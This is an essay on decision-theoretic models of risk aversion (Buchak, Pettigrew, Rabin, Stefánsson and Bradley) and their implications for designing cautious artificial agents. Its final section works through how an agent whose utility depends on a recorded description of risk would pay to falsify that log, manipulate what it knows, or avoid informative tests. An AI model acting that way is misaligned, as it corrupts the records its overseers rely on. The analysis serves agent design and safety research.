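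The same difficulty arises when the units are people. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares a charity that is certain to cure one person of blindness with another that has a 1% chance of curing 101. Curing the hundredth person matters as much as curing the first. Wilkinson therefore distinguishes value, which is proportional to the number of people cured, from utility, which is a concave function of value that also expresses the agent's attitude to risk. On this reading, a designer can use a concave utility function without implying that some patients matter less than others, but the function no longer measures how good the outcomes are.

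### Weighting the chances of doing better

Lara Buchak's *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) describes a different approach, *risk-weighted expected utility*. Her example is a man choosing between a dull but stable job, with a utility of 4, and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7).

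The start-up's expected utility is 4.01. We can reach the same figure by working upwards from the worst case. The man is certain of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of gaining at least 3 more, a 30% chance of gaining another 2 on top of that, and a 1% chance of one more:

$$1 + 0.8 \times 3 + 0.3 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 1 = 4.01.$$

By this standard he should join the start-up.

Buchak's rule changes only the weights. A *risk function* $r$ transforms each probability of doing at least that well before it multiplies the corresponding gain. With $r(p) = p^2$, an 80% chance gets a weight of 0.64 and a 30% chance gets 0.09:

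| Benefit | Size | Chance of getting it | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed minimum | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Rise to moderate success | 3 | 80% | 0.64 |
| Rise to great success | 2 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Rise to amazing success | 1 | 1% | 0.0001 |

The total is now 3.10, and the stable job wins. In general, if a gamble's possible utilities in rising order are $u_1, \dots, u_n$, then

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\big(P(u \ge u_i)\big)\,(u_i - u_{i-1}).$$

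The function $r$ never decreases, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. A convex function such as $p^2$ makes the agent cautious, while a concave one such as $\sqrt{p}$ makes it adventurous. With $\sqrt{p}$, the start-up is worth 4.88.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, shows how to do the same calculation with a weight on each outcome. An outcome's weight is the amount by which $r$ increases when we add its probability to the total probability of all better outcomes. For the start-up, failure has a probability of 20% but a weight of $1 - 0.64 = 0.36$, while great success has a probability of 29% but a weight of about 0.09. If $r$ is strictly increasing, every outcome has a positive weight, so improving any outcome improves the gamble. Easwaran also considers functions that rise or fall without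 limit, which can give the worst outcome infinite weight. That would suit a designer who wants to put the worst case before everything else.

In the running example, the worst outcome is nothing and the only possible gain is 11 units, so the gamble is worth $0.5^2 \times 11 = 2.75$ and the agent takes the 5 units instead. With the function $p^2$, the risk-weighted value equals the average of the worse result from two independent plays of the gamble, because the probability that both results reach a given level is the square of the probability that one does. Here the worse result is 11 units only if the agent wins both times, which happens 25% of the time.

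### Why no curve can reproduce the rule

Testing an agent at every possible probability of winning 11 units would not show which of the two kinds of caution it has. The risk-weighting agent accepts the gamble when $11p^2$ exceeds 5, that is, when the chance of winning is above about 67%. An expected-utility maximizer with utilities of 0, 0.67 and 1 for nothing, 5 and 11 units has the same threshold.

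The Allais choices can distinguish these two kinds of risk aversion. The best-known version has prizes of 1 million and 5 million dollars. The table below uses utilities of 0 for winning nothing, 1 for winning 1 million and 2 for winning 5 million, with a risk function of $p^2$.

| Option | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
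| B | 1% | 89% | 10% | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| D | 89% | 11% | 0% | 0.11 | 0.0121 |

The risk-weighting agent prefers A to B and C to D, as many people do. The expected-utility maximizer prefers B to A and C to D. If we curve its utility function more sharply, it starts to prefer A once the utility of 5 million drops below 1.1, but at that point it also starts to prefer D. So no utility function for money gives an expected-utility maximizer both of the usual preferences. The risk-weighting agent has both whenever the utility of 5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

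The difference comes from how the agent treats one extra percentage point of risk. Moving from A to B reduces the chance of getting at least 1 million from 100% to 99%, which lowers the weight by 0.0199. Moving from D to C reduces the chance of winning anything from 11% to 10%, which lowers the weight by 0.0021. The drop is more than nine times as large when the agent would otherwise be certain of at least 1 million. A fixed utility for each prize can't reflect this, because the weight on a result depends on how it ranks among the possible results.

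Even the original gamble is enough to prove that a rewriting must fail the stronger standard of ranking all policies correctly. Suppose the agent gambles with probability $x$. It ends with at least 5 units with probability $1 - x/2$ and with 11 with probability $x/2$, so the policy's risk-weighted value is

$$5\Big(1-\frac{x}{2}\Big)^2 + 6\Big(\frac{x}{2}\Big)^2 = 5 - 5x + 2.75x^2.$$

This falls until $x$ is about 0.91 and then rises slightly. For any utility function over the three histories, expected utility is a straight line in $x$, so it can't fall and then rise.

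An observer who sees enough of an agent's choices can separate the two sources of caution. Buchak proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, weaker than those of expected utility theory, they determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero point and unit. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity about rewards and choice rules, because Buchak's theorem starts with preferences between many gambles and admits only one family of rules. Assuming that an agent follows a rule from this family is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

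The Allais choices alone don't show why someone made them. The philosopher James Joyce, one of the critics Buchak answers in *Replies to Commentators* (2017), explains the choices by two habits that he and Buchak both consider irrational. People overvalue losses, and the description of a problem affects what they count as a loss. Buchak cites a study by Oliver in which 14 of 38 people made Allais-like choices about health. Of the seven who gave reasons for both choices, two seemed to be weighting probabilities, two seemed to be reacting to losses, and three mixed the two. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that both mechanisms exist. An agent trained on human choices might therefore copy either one.

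### Small stakes and large stakes

Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* summarizes an argument that the economist Matthew Rabin published in 2000 against using curvature to explain everyday caution. Suppose a person would always refuse a coin toss in which they lose $100 or gain $110, however much money they have. If a concave utility function explains the refusal, they must also refuse a toss in which they lose $1,000 or gain any amount, even a billion dollars.

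A rough calculation explains why. Refusing the toss means that the next 110 dollars are worth less to the person than the last 100. On a concave curve, a dollar at the top of this 210-dollar range is therefore worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. Since the person refuses at every level of wealth, the value of a dollar shrinks by at least another eleventh with each 210 dollars gained. After a gain of 21,000 dollars, an extra dollar is worth less than 0.01% of what it is worth now. All possible gains together are worth no more than 2,310 dollars at a dollar's present value. In the other direction, the value of a dollar rises by at least a tenth with each 210 dollars lost, so a loss of 1,680 dollars is enough to outweigh any gain. Rabin's sharper calculation lowers this figure to 1,000 dollars.

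The exponential agent meets Rabin's condition exactly, because its caution is the same at every level of wealth. However large the prize, a 50% chance of it has an expected utility below −0.5, which is the utility of 6.93 units. So the agent prefers 7 units for certain to a 50% chance of a billion. A designer who worries about reckless ambition may not mind this. But the agent would also give up as much as 31 units to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100, so it might go to great lengths to prevent unlikely accidents. A risk-weighting agent with $r(p) = p^2$ would give up only about 0.2 units to remove the same risk, and would choose a 50% chance of a prize over a certain 7 units if the prize exceeded 28.

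Armendt does not think Rabin's argument rules out curvature for a single decision-maker at a single time. The argument applies to Armendt's own preferences only if he would refuse the $110 toss even supposing he were much richer. He might refuse it now, but he judges that he would accept it if he had $100,000 more. A designer can avoid the argument in the same way by choosing a utility function that becomes less curved as wealth grows, but the agent will then be less cautious about small gambles once it is wealthy.

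Buchak's rule has the opposite problem, because it treats a gamble the same way if we multiply all the utilities by a billion. Armendt compares winning or losing 10 units of utility with winning or losing a billion, where losing a billion is something like slow death by torture. He asks whether it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second gamble than the first, as a single risk function implies. Many designers would want this extra caution, and the exponential agent has it. If we shrink the running example to a tenth of its size, so that the choice is between 0.5 units and a 50% chance of 1.1, the exponential agent gambles because it now values the gamble at about 0.53, while the risk-weighting agent still declines.

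### A hundred gambles

Now suppose the agent faces the running gamble 100 times, each with an independent coin toss, and cares only about its total at the end. Declining every time gives it 500 units for certain. Accepting every time gives it 550 on average, with an 18% chance of ending up below 500.

The risk-weighted value of accepting all 100 gambles is the average result of playing the series twice and keeping the worse total. This is about 519, so the risk-weighting agent now prefers to accept them all. The exponential agent values the series at about 406 and still prefers to decline.

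The agents differ because their penalties for risk grow at different rates. Accepting $n$ gambles adds $0.5n$ units to the average total. For the risk-weighting agent, the penalty is proportional to the spread of possible totals and comes to about $3.1\sqrt{n}$, so the gain exceeds the penalty once there are at least 39 gambles. For the exponential agent, the utility of a total is (apart from its sign) the product of a factor for each gamble, so the penalty is 1.44 units per gamble however many there are. If this agent would reject a gamble once, it would therefore reject any number of repetitions.

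In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) uses this effect to object to Buchak. People face long series of choices, and on common assumptions about planning, a rational agent chooses according to its attitude to the whole series. Buchak's rule then recommends approximately the same choices as expected utility theory. Thoma argues that a defender who relaxes those assumptions can no longer claim that the rule describes a steady disposition towards risk.

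The objection depends on how the agent plans. Suppose our agent has reached its last gamble. Its past winnings are fixed, so it faces the original choice between 5 and 2.75 and declines. It can foresee this at the 99th gamble, so it has the same reason to decline that one, and so on back to the first. It ends up with 500 by choosing afresh each time, although at the start it preferred the plan worth 519. To follow that plan, it needs what Wilkinson calls *resolute choice*, which means choosing at each step what the best overall plan requires. An agent that can revise its own caution could do that instead. The exponential agent doesn't have this problem, because its separate choices match its plan.

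Wilkinson thinks that, even in the long run, theories of risk aversion can still disagree with simple averaging when the options have equal averages, when the stakes are unusually high, when few decisions remain, and for some attitudes to risk. If the stakes in our example are a hundred times larger, the agent chooses once between 500 units for certain and a 50% chance of 1,100. The gamble's risk-weighted value is 275, so the agent declines it. The value is the same for 100 small gambles that are all decided by a single coin toss. So if copies of one AI system all rely on the same mistaken assumption, the number of copies gives the agent no reason to be less cautious.

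It can also take a very large number of repetitions before a risk-averse agent prefers the risky option. Wilkinson's risky charity cures 1.01 people on average, 1% more than the safe one. He claims that an agent with $r(p) = p^2$ would prefer the risky charity from 11 repetitions onwards, but this appears to be a mistake. At 11 repetitions, the risky charity's risk-weighted value is about 1.1 cures, against 11 for the safe one, and it only overtakes the safe one after more than 320,000 repetitions.

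Wilkinson's theorem about concave utility also needs a correction. On this theorem, an expected-utility maximizer eventually agrees with simple averaging if its aversion to gambles of a fixed size strictly rises or strictly falls with wealth. This condition excludes the exponential agent, whose aversion is constant, but it needs to exclude other agents too. An agent with the utility function $-e^{-x/10} - e^{-x/5}$ meets the condition because it becomes less cautious as it gets richer. But it still declines the running gamble in a series of any length, because declining gives each of the two terms a higher expected value.

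Finally, the long-run argument assumes that an agent that loses one gamble can still play the next. *Risk* describes a start-up investment with a 20% chance of paying back tenfold and an 80% chance of paying nothing. An investor who receives £100,000 each year for ten years and puts each sum into a different start-up, without reinvesting profits, has an 89% chance of doing at least as well as someone who keeps all the money in the bank. The risk-weighting agent would invest, because it values the series at about £1.3 million, compared with £1 million for the bank. But an investor who stakes everything they have each time will almost certainly be bankrupt after ten rounds, even though their expected wealth doubles with every round. The risk-weighting agent values that plan at about a ten-thousandth of the initial stake and refuses it.

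Applying Buchak's rule to whole histories preserves caution about irreversible losses but removes most caution about small, independent gambles. This is reasonable when only the total matters. It is harder to accept when each gamble is a medical treatment for a different patient, because a good total does not help the patients whose treatment fails.

### Where an outcome ends

Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raise another objection, which Buchak answers in her replies. Receiving a million dollars is a further gamble, because money is not valuable for its own sake and what it leads to is uncertain. It may buy a house that brings a lifelong friendship with a neighbour, or one with lead in the soil.

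Expected utility theory can ignore this, because we can always replace a gamble within a gamble by its expected utility, but Buchak's rule does not allow the replacement. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent either 5 units or a ticket for the running gamble. If we first value the ticket at 2.75 and then apply the rule to the coin toss, the answer is 3.31. If we instead apply the rule directly to the final results (a 25% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 5 units and a 25% chance of 11), the answer is 3.19. Buchak accepts that the rule applies only to fully specified outcomes, so 3.19 is the correct value.

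Thoma and Weisberg redo the Allais calculation, replacing each sum of money with a bell curve of possible utilities, centred on 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes. When the standard deviation is 0.2, the "safe" million is worth about 0.887 and option B about 0.900, so the risk-weighting agent gambles in both pairs. No risk function of the form $p^x$ restores the Allais preferences at this or any larger standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1, exponents from 2.05 to 2.9 restore them, but the agent must then be almost certain that its life will turn out better with the million than without it.

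Buchak first replies that the model is too simple. She lowers the utility of 5 million to 1.3, since a second or third million probably adds little for most people. She also argues that the curves should be lopsided, because life with a million dollars will probably be great but has a small chance of going badly, while life without it will probably be fine but has a small chance of being great. With these changes she recovers the preferences using $p^2$ and a spread she gives as 0.17. However, 0.17 is the lopsided curve's scale parameter. The curve's standard deviation is about 0.106, hardly larger than the value Thoma and Weisberg consider implausible. Buchak calls such models speculative.

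She also replies that we should take the prizes in a thought experiment at face value. Nobody who imagines choosing the certain million is thinking about lead in the soil. People's reasoning would be sound if their choices were that simple, and her rule would capture it. People who reason this way about more complicated choices are misapplying the reasoning, and the rule rightly does not justify what they choose.

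This is a fair defence of the rule as an account of rational choice, but it is less useful to someone who wants an agent to behave cautiously in practice. Suppose the agent's final total also depends on unrelated events, which follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 55 units. One running gamble then adds very little to the spread, so its risk-weighted value rises from 2.75 to about 5.3 and the agent accepts it. In the long series, the other 99 gambles had the same effect. Unrelated risks don't change the exponential agent's choice, because they multiply the expected utility of both options by the same factor.

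A designer of an artificial agent can at least decide what counts as an outcome. If an outcome is the result of one task, the agent will be cautious about each task, but if it is everything that happens from start to finish, the same risk function will make the agent much bolder. The risk function alone therefore doesn't determine how cautious the agent is.

### Concave utility and step-by-step rewards

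The exponential agent's preferences pass easily into a utility function over histories. If $G(h)$ is the total reward collected in history $h$, the function is simply

$$U(h) = -e^{-G(h)/10}.$$

Skalse and Abate prove that the Markovian rewards usual in reinforcement learning cannot express this function. Suppose two reward functions put all conceivable histories in the same order, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0.5. Then their totals must satisfy

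$$G_1 = b\,G_2 + a$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$, with $b$ positive. The exponential function keeps the order of the original totals but bends the scale, so no second reward function can have it as its total, unless the original reward was trivial. The same argument excludes the logarithm and the other standard concave functions. It is not clear whether the theorem needs the condition on $\gamma$, but Skalse and Abate note that values in practice are typically at least 0.9.

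They explain intuitively that a cautious agent's decision may depend on how much it has already collected, whereas a Markovian reward always has an optimal policy that ignores the past. The exponential agent's decisions don't depend on what it has already collected, but discounting makes them depend on the time. If $\gamma = 0.9$, each repetition of the running gamble has stakes 10% smaller than the last, and this agent accepts gambles when the stakes are small enough. It declines the first eleven offers and accepts every one from the twelfth onwards. If a Markovian reward makes declining the first offer better than accepting it, the same must be true of the twelfth, unless the state records the time.

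The theorem concerns all conceivable histories, but a particular environment may allow far fewer. If its paths branch and never rejoin, a designer can place the right reward at the end of each branch and reproduce any transformation of the total. Skalse and Abate consider this unsatisfactory because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment, and the resulting reward would not produce the same behaviour in a different one.

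Skalse and Abate point out that specialized algorithms for risk-sensitive reinforcement learning already exist, and a designer could use one of those. In a task of fixed length, the designer could also add a running total of what the agent has collected to the state and give the whole reward, $-e^{-G/10}$, at the last step. The total is enough because the agent's utility depends only on what it actually collected. Buchak's rule requires more information, since the weight it gives to ending up with nothing depends on how likely the agent was to do better.

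## Putting the risk taken into the description of the outcome

An extended history can include the information that Buchak's rule uses. If the description of an outcome includes the gamble that produced it, then "11 units, won at even odds" and "11 units, received for certain" are different outcomes and can have different utilities. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2015) uses this idea in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* to defend the standard rule, arguing that the standard rule can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows.

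Pettigrew wants to include risk in the description of the outcome partly because he thinks the value an agent assigns to an option should be an estimate of the utility it will produce, and that good estimates are expectations. Buchak illustrates his argument with a coin toss in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. A bet on heads and a bet on tails each pay 100 or nothing, and not betting pays 50. An expected-utility maximizer values all three options at 50, while an agent with the risk function $r(p) = p^2$ values each bet at only 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other nothing, so the first agent's squared errors add up to 5,000 and the second agent's to 6,250. Buchak replies that even if the cautious agent's estimates are worse by this measure, it doesn't follow that the agent will choose an option that is worse however the coin lands. Pettigrew's proposal keeps the agent's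 choices the same but changes the quantity being estimated.

### The construction

Take a gamble $f$ and one of its possible results $x$. Pettigrew multiplies the ordinary utility of $x$ by a factor $s$:

$$u^*(x,f) = s\,u(x), \qquad s = \frac{r(P(\text{at least as good as } x)) - r(P(\text{better than } x))}{P(\text{exactly as good as } x)}.$$

The numerator is the weight that Buchak's rule gives to results as good as $x$, and the denominator is their probability. When we take the ordinary expectation of $u^*$, the probabilities cancel, leaving the risk-weighted value.

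In the running example with $r(p) = p^2$, winning has a probability of 0.5 and a weight of 0.25, so $s = 0.5$ and the 11 units count as 5.5. Losing has $s = 1.5$, but it yields 0 units and so still counts as 0. The gamble's expected utility is therefore $0.5 \times 5.5 + 0.5 \times 0 = 2.75$, as before. For a certain 5 units, $s = 1$ and the utility stays at 5, so the agent declines the gamble.

The same calculation for the man considering the start-up gives these figures:

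| Result | Utility | Probability | Weight | Factor $s$ | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1 | 20% | 0.36 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Moderate success | 4 | 50% | 0.55 | 1.1 | 4.4 |
| Great success | 6 | 29% | 0.0899 | 0.31 | 1.86 |
| Amazing success | 7 | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The expectation of the last column is 3.10, the start-up's risk-weighted value. Pettigrew explains the pattern in a draft of his argument, *Buchak on risk and rationality III*. A cautious agent that gets the worst result knows it was sure of at least that much and had a chance of more, so it values the result more than it would if the result had been certain. An agent that gets the best result knows it was lucky, so it values the result less than it would if the result had been certain.

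Buchak had considered a very similar construction and rejected it because it didn't give a unique factor to each event when two events led to equally good results. Suppose a gamble has a 30% chance of paying 3, a 40% chance of paying 6, and two other events that each pay 5, one with a probability of 20% and the other 10%. If we calculate a separate factor for each event, the 20% event gets 1.2 or 1.0, depending on which of the two we list first. Pettigrew pools the two events and gives both a factor of 1.1. Buchak accepts that this solves the problem.

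Pettigrew also shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy Buchak's axioms has a unique probability function and, once we fix the zero point and unit of $u$, a unique $u^*$ of this form. The function $u^*$ is therefore not trivial. Its definition doesn't mention the agent's policy, and it makes the same predictions about new gambles as Buchak's rule. But $s$ still contains the risk function $r$, and the agent can't work out what 11 units are worth without first doing the risk-weighting calculation for the gamble that produced them.

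### Gambles as means

In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak objects to redescriptions of this kind because they no longer treat gambles as means to outcomes. As Pettigrew presents it, her argument starts from the premise that decision theory formalizes means–end reasoning. An agent reasons in this way only if it assigns utilities to its ends and derives the value of each means from those utilities. But "11 units, won at even odds" is partly an end and partly the means of reaching it. An agent that assigns basic utilities to such mixtures is therefore not choosing means to its ends.

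Pettigrew rejects the second premise. He borrows a case from Bernard Williams in which someone must either shoot a prisoner or let a firing squad kill a group that includes the same prisoner. It isn't irrational to care whether one kills the prisoner oneself, so a rational agent can care about how an outcome came about. Buchak could reply that moral cases are special, but Pettigrew sees no reason to think so. He adds that his account still includes something very like an end, since the agent uses the utility of receiving 11 units for certain as the reference point for calculating the utility of winning 11 units in any particular gamble.

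The example shows that utilities may depend on more than the final result, but it gives less support to the particular utilities in Pettigrew's construction. In the table above, moderate success at the start-up ranks above great success there. The man ran the same risk in both cases, so a dislike of risk can't explain this ranking.

### Outcomes that nobody can have for certain

Buchak finds the same reversal in an example of Pettigrew's. She allows that it may not be devastating, because when an outcome's description includes the risk taken, its utility perhaps needn't reflect which outcome the agent would prefer to have for certain. But this concession creates a problem for measuring such utilities.

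Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the best-known derivation of both probabilities and utilities from preferences, requires a *constant option* for every outcome, which delivers that outcome whatever happens. If an agent prefers a constant 11 units to a constant 5, then 11 units have the higher utility. But no option can deliver "11 units, won at even odds" whatever happens, because an agent certain to get the units would not have won them at even odds. To apply the theorem to Pettigrew's outcomes, we would therefore need the agent's preferences about options that are impossible even in principle.

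Pettigrew avoids this by applying Buchak's theorem to ordinary prizes, which an agent can have for certain, and then multiplying by $s$. However, the agent's choices between gambles constrain only the expected utility of the described outcomes, not the utility of each one. Utilities of 5.5 for winning and 0 for losing give an expected utility of 2.75, but so do 3.5 and 2, or 25.5 and −20. Pettigrew's formula selects one of these pairs by stipulation.

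Which pair it selects depends on where we put the zero of the original utility scale. Under Buchak's rule this makes no difference, since adding 10 to every utility adds 10 to the value of every option. Under Pettigrew's formula it can change the order of the outcomes:

| Original utility of nothing | 5 for certain | 11 won by the gamble | Nothing, after losing the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5.5 | 0 |
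| 10 | 15 | 10.5 | 15 |
| −11 | −6 | 0 | −16.5 |

All three rows lead to the same choices between gambles, but in the second row losing ranks above winning. Buchak concludes that if there is a fact about how an agent ranks these outcomes, $u^*$ can't track it. In her view, the function conflates how much the agent wants something with how the agent treats risk.

A designer who wants a sensible ranking could set the zero at the best outcome the agent could reach. The last row does this if no reachable outcome is better than 11 units. With a convex risk function, a better result of a gamble then never ranks below a worse result of the same gamble. For the start-up, the new utilities are −10.8, −3.3, −0.31 and 0, which are in the right order. However, the agent's choices between gambles give no reason to prefer this zero to any other, and the choice of zero affects behaviour once the agent can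 alter the record of the risks it took.

### When any difference may distinguish outcomes

Without Pettigrew's formula, we could choose the utilities for each gamble separately, because no described outcome belongs to more than one gamble. We could then represent any ranking of gambles, using any probabilities. Buchak calls this the proliferation of beliefs and desires. An observer who knew how an agent ranked two gambles could therefore infer nothing about how the agent ranked a third.

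The same freedom to redescribe outcomes can make the axioms trivial. Independence constrains an agent only if the same outcome can occur in different gambles. If each outcome's description includes the gamble it came from, no two gambles share an outcome, and no preferences between the original gambles can violate the axiom. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, quote the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero".

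Baccelli and Mongin examine a popular redescription of the Allais choices in terms of regret. Someone who turns down a certain 100 million francs and then wins nothing will probably regret it, while someone who would probably have won nothing whichever option they chose will regret it less. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing, without regret" are different outcomes, the Allais choices no longer break any axiom. But the redescription is incomplete. A person who takes the certain 100 million may also regret missing 500 million, and once we include that regret, the result depends on how the regrets balance. Baccelli and Mongin then try to develop the idea using formal theories of regret and disappointment, but find that these can either preserve the axiom or reproduce the Allais choices, not both.

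Pettigrew's version does better on completeness, because his formula covers every outcome of every gamble, and it reproduces the Allais choices. But it still satisfies independence only because the axiom no longer applies to anything.

In *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, Wolfgang Schwarz takes an agent's utility function to cover everything the agent ultimately cares about. Like Shah, he accepts that any behaviour is then compatible with expected utility theory, and he doesn't mind this. Someone who wants predictions has to add assumptions about what agents care about, and Schwarz mentions Pettigrew's version of Buchak's theory as an example. On this view, the rewriting gets its content from the formula for $s$, not from the principle of maximizing expected utility.

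John Broome offers a stricter answer in *Weighing Goods* (1991). He argues that we should treat two outcomes as different if and only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. In his example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice could escape the charge of inconsistency by treating staying at home as two different outcomes, depending on whether he turned down Rome or mountaineering, since turning down mountaineering would make him look like a coward. Broome's principle allows this only if it is rational for Maurice to care about the difference.

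The principle gives plausible results for some risks. Suppose two patients recover equally well, but one patient's surgeon exposed them to a needless 10% chance of death. It seems rational to prefer the history without that risk, so we may treat the two recoveries as different outcomes.

The principle is much less helpful in the running example. Suppose one agent received 11 units for certain, another won 11 units by gambling, and neither feels any anxiety or regret. If it isn't rational to prefer one of these outcomes to the other, as a defender of expected utility theory can say, they are the same outcome and the Allais choices remain irrational. If it is rational to prefer the certain 11 units, the outcomes are different and the Allais choices may be consistent. We therefore can't use the principle to decide whether risk-weighting is rational, because we must answer much the same question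 before we can apply it.

Baccelli and Mongin also point out an ambiguity in "rational", which could mean that a preference fits the agent's other attitudes or that the preference is itself justified. They endorse James Dreier's objection that a possible reason for distinguishing two outcomes doesn't excuse an agent that has no such reason. Of the principles they discuss, they think the best is to distinguish outcomes when the agent actually prefers one to the other. It is hard to find out whether a person has such a preference, but a designer who writes an agent's utility function by hand knows whether the agent does.

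Schwarz objects to Broome that someone who irrationally prefers one outcome to another will still give something up to get it, and this point matters more for safety. If we define the two as the same outcome, so that the person's utility function can't rank one above the other, we will fail to predict this behavior. Similarly, an artificial agent whose utility depends on a record of risk will act on that record, whether or not its preference counts as rational.

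### Chances as objects of desire

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, also treat caution as something an agent wants, but they take the desire to be about chances. Buchak holds that the risk function represents how an agent structures the pursuit of its aims, not a belief or a desire. Stefánsson and Bradley find this hard to accept. They argue that someone who values every dollar equally, yet prefers a sure 5 dollars to a gamble worth 5 on average, wants the world to be a certain way, and will try to make it so by refusing bets and hedging the ones they already have.

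Stefánsson and Bradley's framework extends a theory by Richard Jeffrey in which agents assign *desirability* to propositions. When A and B can't both be true, the desirability of "A or B" is the average of their desirabilities, weighted by how likely the agent considers each. Stefánsson and Bradley add propositions about objective chances, such as "the chance of winning 11 units is 50%". The agent compares propositions directly, so the theory doesn't need constant options.

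They keep this averaging over the agent's own uncertainty but drop two assumptions about chances. The first is *linearity*, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires:

$$V(\text{the chance of each } X_i \text{ is } x_i) = \sum_i x_i\,V(X_i).$$

The second assumption is *chance neutrality*, that an agent that knows which outcome occurred no longer cares how likely it was. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that both assumptions are claims about what is worth wanting and that consistency requires neither. Without linearity, preferences between lotteries with known chances need not satisfy independence, so the Allais choices are permissible.

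Suppose an agent assigns a desirability of $11p^2$ to a chance $p$ of winning 11 units. It values the gamble in the running example at 2.75, so it takes the 5 units. By the averaging rule, "11 units, and the chance was 50%" and "nothing, and the chance was 50%" must have an average desirability of 2.75. If the second is worth 0, the first is worth 5.5, which is Pettigrew's figure. Here, though, the two values express the agent's attitudes to two propositions and need not come from a formula. Attitudes to chances can also differ from one good to another. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine a professional gambler who maximizes average winnings in the casino but refuses to take risks with his health.

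This approach departs from Buchak's rule when the agent doesn't know the chances. Suppose an agent can bet on either of two coins, and each bet pays 11 units on heads. One coin is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, which the agent considers equally likely. Buchak's rule values both bets at 2.75, because the agent's probability of winning is 50% either way. In Stefánsson and Bradley's framework, the bet on the second coin has either a 100% chance of winning, worth 11, or no chance, worth 0. The agent averages these and gets 5.5, while the bet on the fair coin is still worth 2.75. It therefore ranks the bet on the second coin above a guaranteed 5 units, and the bet on the fair coin below.

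Most people have the opposite preference between the coins because they like to know the chances. Stefánsson and Bradley can represent this too, by making each additional percentage point of chance worth less than the one before. The agent's caution must then come from a utility function for units that flattens even more sharply. Designers have reason to care which version they build, because much of what an artificial agent doesn't know resembles the second coin. For example, a bridge design either has a fatal flaw or doesn't, and an agent that is cautious only about known chances would gamble on it too readily.

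### Acting on the record of risk

An agent that dislikes having run a risk may try to change the chances, but this alone doesn't show that the rewriting has failed. Suppose the agent must take the gamble from the running example but can pay to raise its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. Under Buchak's rule, the gamble's value rises from 2.75 to 3.96, so the agent will pay up to 1.21 units. An agent with Pettigrew's utilities will pay the same amount, because his formula reproduces the risk-weighted value of every gamble, including those that involve a payment. The two agents agree whenever the description of the risk is accurate and covers the whole plan from the start.

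Suppose the designer stores the description in a log that the agent can edit. Before taking the gamble, the agent changes the recorded chance of winning from 50% to 100%, so the utility function treats the result as one received for certain. The true chance is still 50%, but a win now counts as 11 instead of 5.5, which gives the gamble an expected utility of 5.5. This is more than the 5 from the safe option, so the agent will give up as much as 0.5 units of utility for access to the log. An agent using Buchak's rule works from its own estimate of the chances, so it values the gamble at 2.75 and declines it whatever the log contains.

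The agent can also tamper with the log afterwards, and whether it gains by doing so depends on where we put the arbitrary zero. If nothing has an original utility of 0, an agent that has won can raise its utility from 5.5 to 11 by making the win look certain, while an agent that has lost gains nothing by tampering. If we put the zero at 11 units instead, an agent that has won gains nothing, while an agent that has lost can raise its utility from −16.5 to −11. In each case the agent will give up as much as 5.5 units to falsify the log. The two utility functions lead to the same choices between gambles, so we can't tell from those choices alone whether an agent will falsify the log after a win or after a loss. Under Buchak's rule, an agent that already has its prize won't give up anything for a different log entry.

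Securing the log removes these incentives, but the agent may still influence an accurate entry by controlling what it knows. Pettigrew's formula uses the agent's own probabilities, which change as it learns. Suppose the log records the agent's probability of winning just before the prize is paid. The agent accepts the gamble, then looks at the coin. If it has won, the log correctly shows a probability of 100% and the units count as 11. Looking therefore raises the gamble's expected utility from 2.75 to 5.5, and the agent accepts a gamble it was supposed to refuse. Buchak's rule, applied to the whole plan, still gives 2.75, because looking at the coin doesn't change the agent's chance of getting 11 units.

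Other ways of recording risk in the outcome give the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose a designer replaces Pettigrew's formula with a penalty of 6 units whenever the agent goes through with a gamble while its estimated chance of winning is below two thirds. A machine yields 11 units with a chance of either 60% or 80%, and the agent considers the two equally likely. Its estimate is 70%, so it expects 7.7 units and no penalty. A free test would reveal which chance is correct. If the agent can no longer withdraw from the gamble, the test can't improve its decision, but half the time the result would lower its estimate to 60% and trigger the penalty. The agent would therefore give up as much as 3 units to avoid the test. An agent using Buchak's rule would be indifferent to taking it.

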